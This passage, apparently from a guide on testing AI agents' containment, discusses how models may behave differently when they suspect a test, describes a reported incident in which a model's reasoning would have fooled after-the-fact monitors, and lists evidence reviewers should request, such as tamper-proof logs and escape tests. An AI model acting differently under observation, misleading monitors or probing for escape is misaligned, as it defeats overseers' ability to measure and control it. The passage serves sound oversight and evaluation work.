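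A model that suspects it is being tested may act more carefully, but it may also act more recklessly if it thinks its targets are imaginary, as the simulated exercise suggests. The measured rate could therefore be too low or too high.

A model's explanations can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour.

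The firm can make its own tests more realistic by copying a real month's job and using realistic names and figures. It should still give more weight to the scripted tests of the boundary, because a blocked network connection stays blocked whether or not the model detects the test.

### Evidence a reviewer should ask for

- A boundary statement that gives the exact versions and settings of the model and software, in enough detail for somebody else to rebuild the environment, and lists anything that remains unproved.
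- The results of probes run from the agent's own account before each job, with at least one permitted and one forbidden address, and proof that a failed probe stops the job.
- For each known channel, the remedy, a measurement taken with the remedy in place, and an explanation of why the test covers other uses of the same channel.
- Network and file records kept where the agent can't change them.
- The number of runs, attempts and tokens behind every conduct score, and which safeguards were on.
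- The results of an escape test inside a second enclosure, including how often the model refused or gave up.
- How often the model voiced suspicion of a test, with separate results for the runs in which it didn't.
- The date of the last full test, and a list of everything that has changed since.
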